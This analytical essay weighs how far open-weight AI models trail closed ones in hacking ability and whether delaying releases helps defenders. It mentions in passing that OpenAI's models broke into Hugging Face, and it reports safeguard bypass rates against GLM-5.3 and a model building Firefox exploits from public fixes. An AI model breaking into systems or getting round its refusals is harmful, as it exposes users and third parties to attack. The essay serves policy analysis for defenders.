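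A lag of this length means a large difference in ability. The AI safety firm Lyptus Research measured how long humans need for the hacking tasks that models complete half the time. That task length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks about 61% as long, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about 43% as long. If the best closed models manage three-hour tasks, open-weight models would manage tasks of roughly 1.3 to 1.8 hours.

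OpenAI's Astra, released on September 3, has completed AISI's hardest network, which neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could do. If the lag is again four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and early April 2027. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

### Why general benchmarks show a shorter lag

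Open-weight models seem much closer to closed models in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the model matched a score that a public closed model had reached only 64 days earlier. By December 3, the gap had grown to 93 days because no stronger open-weight model had appeared in the 29 days since. The 64-day figure corresponds to T because it measures how long the comparable model took to arrive. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag in general ability of four months for the first part of 2026.

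Part of the difference may come from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks, but by eight to ten months on ones with private questions. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so an index that relies on public tests will understate how far behind open-weight models are.

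Hacking ability may also be harder to copy than general ability. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking answers, so a rival training a model on Claude's output would collect few of them. The Decoder suggested this might explain the uneven results of Kimi K3, Moonshot's summer model. In tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 never took full control of its target in 41 attempts at writing exploits, while the most cyber-capable models succeeded in 20 on average.

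The explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, misuse classifiers protect a lab's lead as well as the public. In this case they did not protect the lead for long. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about three months after K3 and matched Mythos 5.

Both lag measures cover only released models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A lab that keeps a model entirely internal may therefore have a longer lead than these figures show, but outside defenders don't benefit until the lab shares the model or its findings.

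### What the lag is worth to defenders

The table applies AISI's range of four to seven months to three kinds of software. The repair time of half a month is the average for a serious flaw in Project Glasswing, and the other repair times are invented. All figures are in months.

| Software | Find | Fix | Install | D | Time to spare if T = 4 | Time to spare if T = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
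| Browser that updates itself | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Business server software | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| Hospital equipment | 1 | 3 | 8 | 12 | −8 | −5 |

Browser users are safe in both cases, businesses are safe only if the lag is seven months, and hospitals are safe in neither. But a delay can be worthwhile even when the result is negative, because it shortens the period of exposure. The hospital would have been exposed for all 12 months if the lab had given everyone the model without safeguards on the first day, and a four-month lag reduces that to eight.

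In general, the delay shortens the exposure by T or D, whichever is smaller. The browser gains at most two months, however long the delay, while the hospital benefits from every extra month up to twelve. Longer delays therefore help slow defenders most, though these defenders are also the least likely to have early access to the model. For the business, installing fixes a month sooner shortens the exposure as much as an extra month of delay would, and it does not depend on what any lab does.

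The calculation is too optimistic in assuming that attackers learn nothing from the repairs. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. They gave the model up to 48 hours for each version and spent about $1,000 on computing each time. It built a working attack on each of the six versions released between September 17 and October 26. An attacker could read files on a user's computer if the user just visited a web page.

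The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Still, the Firefox result means a flaw can become dangerous within two days of its fix becoming public, even if the model that first found it is months ahead of anything attackers have. Firefox and Chrome both update weekly, which may be too slow. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

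### Theft, copying and rivals that do not wait

Theft could reduce T to almost zero. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, point out that a country that wants to catch up with the leaders has to steal a model before its release, because a released model is already months old. Holding a model back therefore lengthens the period when it is most worth stealing, so a lab that does this needs better weight security.

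The documented breaches are less serious than a theft of weights. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025, a staff member at the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. A state that stole a leading lab's weights would probably keep the model to itself, so T would be close to zero for that state and unchanged for criminals.

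Distillation is slower than theft but needs no break-in. In July 2026, Anthropic argued that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch and can bring China's best models within a few months of America's, though not level with them. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it sells models that others want to copy. Nobody has published a measurement of how many months distillation saves. Restricting access to a model should slow distillation considerably, since only approved users can collect the model's answers, but it doesn't slow a rival's own research.

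The best-documented way to lose the time gained by holding a model back is for rivals to release theirs without waiting. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, and Z.ai published no safety framework for it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In simulated tests of its successor, GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards 64–100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. Better refusals would have helped only a little, because anyone running the weights can remove the refusals.

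A closed rival can catch up even sooner, and Anthropic's lead over its nearest competitor was much shorter than its lead over open-weight developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, and both made their jump in AISI's tests in the same month. But OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with safeguards, so it did not end the defenders' head start as an uncontrolled model would have.

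### Removing hacking skill before release

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights by removing cyberattack material from the training text and reinforcement learning environments, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. Moonshot said it did not want to publish open weights that would raise the absolute limit of cyber capability.

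Most misuse safeguards stop working when a developer publishes a model's weights. A skill the model never learned is harder for an attacker to add, because teaching it takes suitable data, computing power and expertise.

Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills had a modest effect. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The older K3 had solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, solved 85.7%. The cuts therefore put K3.1 Pro just below a model that attackers could already download, which fits Moonshot's stated aim.

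Without the cuts, Moonshot would have gained about 57 percentage points in the roughly three months between K3 and K3.1 Pro. At that pace, the 9.5 points it gave up equal about two weeks of progress. The true figure may be higher, since the last points on a test are usually the hardest to gain.

The method is limited because much of hacking is programming, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model's programming ability. The released model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, and it refused none of the tasks. Removing more material might have had a larger effect, but it would probably also have made the model worse at coding. Even so, the case shows that an open-weight developer can do something about misuse without abandoning open release, with a trade-off that Moonshot was willing to accept.

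### Flaws and attacks in autumn 2026

In October 2026, software makers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to speak of "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took this as the point when AI's risks to cybersecurity began to become real. But a successful search by defenders could also produce a wave of disclosures, and a disclosed flaw has not necessarily been used in an attack. Lambert cites a report that emergency responders were under strain, and thinks this may mean the system was working.

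Lambert also mentions a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance in late October, but treats it as weak evidence because the industry has a long history of hacks.

Sanabria (2026) reports in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index* that by September attackers were using AI to write more convincing phishing messages, clone websites and carry out parts of some attacks. Opportunistic attackers had little need for zero-days, because they do no more work than they have to and flaws that were years old still worked. Sanabria had seen no rise in the use of zero-days, but expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it can carry out a whole attack for them.

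Holding back the strongest models does little against attacks of this kind, because exploiting an old flaw does not take a frontier model. A cheap open-weight model may be enough, or illicitly resold access to a commercial one. Better identity checks could stop only the resale. It is harder to say whether restricting the strongest models prevented something worse. Steady use of zero-days is consistent with the restrictions having worked, but also with attackers having had no use for better models yet. The coming months should be more informative, because attackers could not download a model of Mythos 5's class until November 4.

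### Whether a delay hands the lead to careless labs

The main objection to holding models back is that a careful lab only gives its lead to a careless one, which soon reaches the same abilities, releases them with weaker safeguards, and gains customers and influence. Uren (2026) went further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing in June that progress in open-weight models had already made the dispute about restricting Mythos moot.

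The measurements support part of this. No lab has kept a lead in hacking ability for even a year, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards while American labs were restricting comparable models. But "moot" is too strong, because the lag starts again with each new model. By the time Kimi matched June's best closed models, Astra had surpassed them. Restricting Mythos 5 today would do little to stop someone who can run Kimi, but restricting Astra's most advanced hacking abilities might still help.

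Rivals have also shown some restraint. A week after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April, OpenAI introduced its own more permissive hacking model for vetted users only. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, when Anthropic had also paused some of its riskier training. In October, Moonshot made its cuts, and China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware. It is unclear how much of this was imitation, since OpenAI had begun verifying defenders in February, before Anthropic's announcement, and slowed Astra after its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Whatever the motive, more than one of the labs nearest to the front has slowed down.

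Another reply is that poor security gives the lead away too. Suppose a lab leads by L months, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. The chance of theft is p if the lab carries on, but falls to q if it delays its model by d months to improve security. The delay increases the lab's expected lead if

(1 − q)(L − d) > (1 − p)L

In an invented example, a lab has a five-month lead that theft would erase, and delaying its model by a month and a half cuts the chance of theft from 40% to 10%. The expected lead is then 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15 months with the delay and 0.6 × 5 = 3 months without it, so waiting is slightly better. If the lead is only two months, the expected lead is 0.45 months with the delay and 1.2 months without it, so waiting is much worse. The reply therefore works for a lab that is well ahead but not for one in a close race, and the leading American labs are usually in a close race.

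However, the sum counts every lost month equally, and it matters who gains from the loss. A delay mostly benefits the closest competitor, which for Anthropic is another American company with fairly strong safeguards, while a theft benefits a foreign state or a criminal group with no safeguards. Someone worried about misuse should accept a somewhat shorter lead in exchange for a lower chance of theft, even where the lab would prefer not to delay.

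The objection is also weaker if ordinary attackers can rely on flaws that are years old, because the damage then depends more on unpatched systems than on who owns the best model. A few weeks' lead makes little difference to that damage. It could matter far more once AI does most AI research, because a lab that reaches that point first could use its models to extend its lead. The objection would then be about power over the technology rather than hacking, and giving defenders a head start would not address it.

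Anthropic's current pretraining delay is six weeks, much less than the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking ability. A delay that short is unlikely by itself to put an open-weight model in the lead, though it could easily put OpenAI in the lead.
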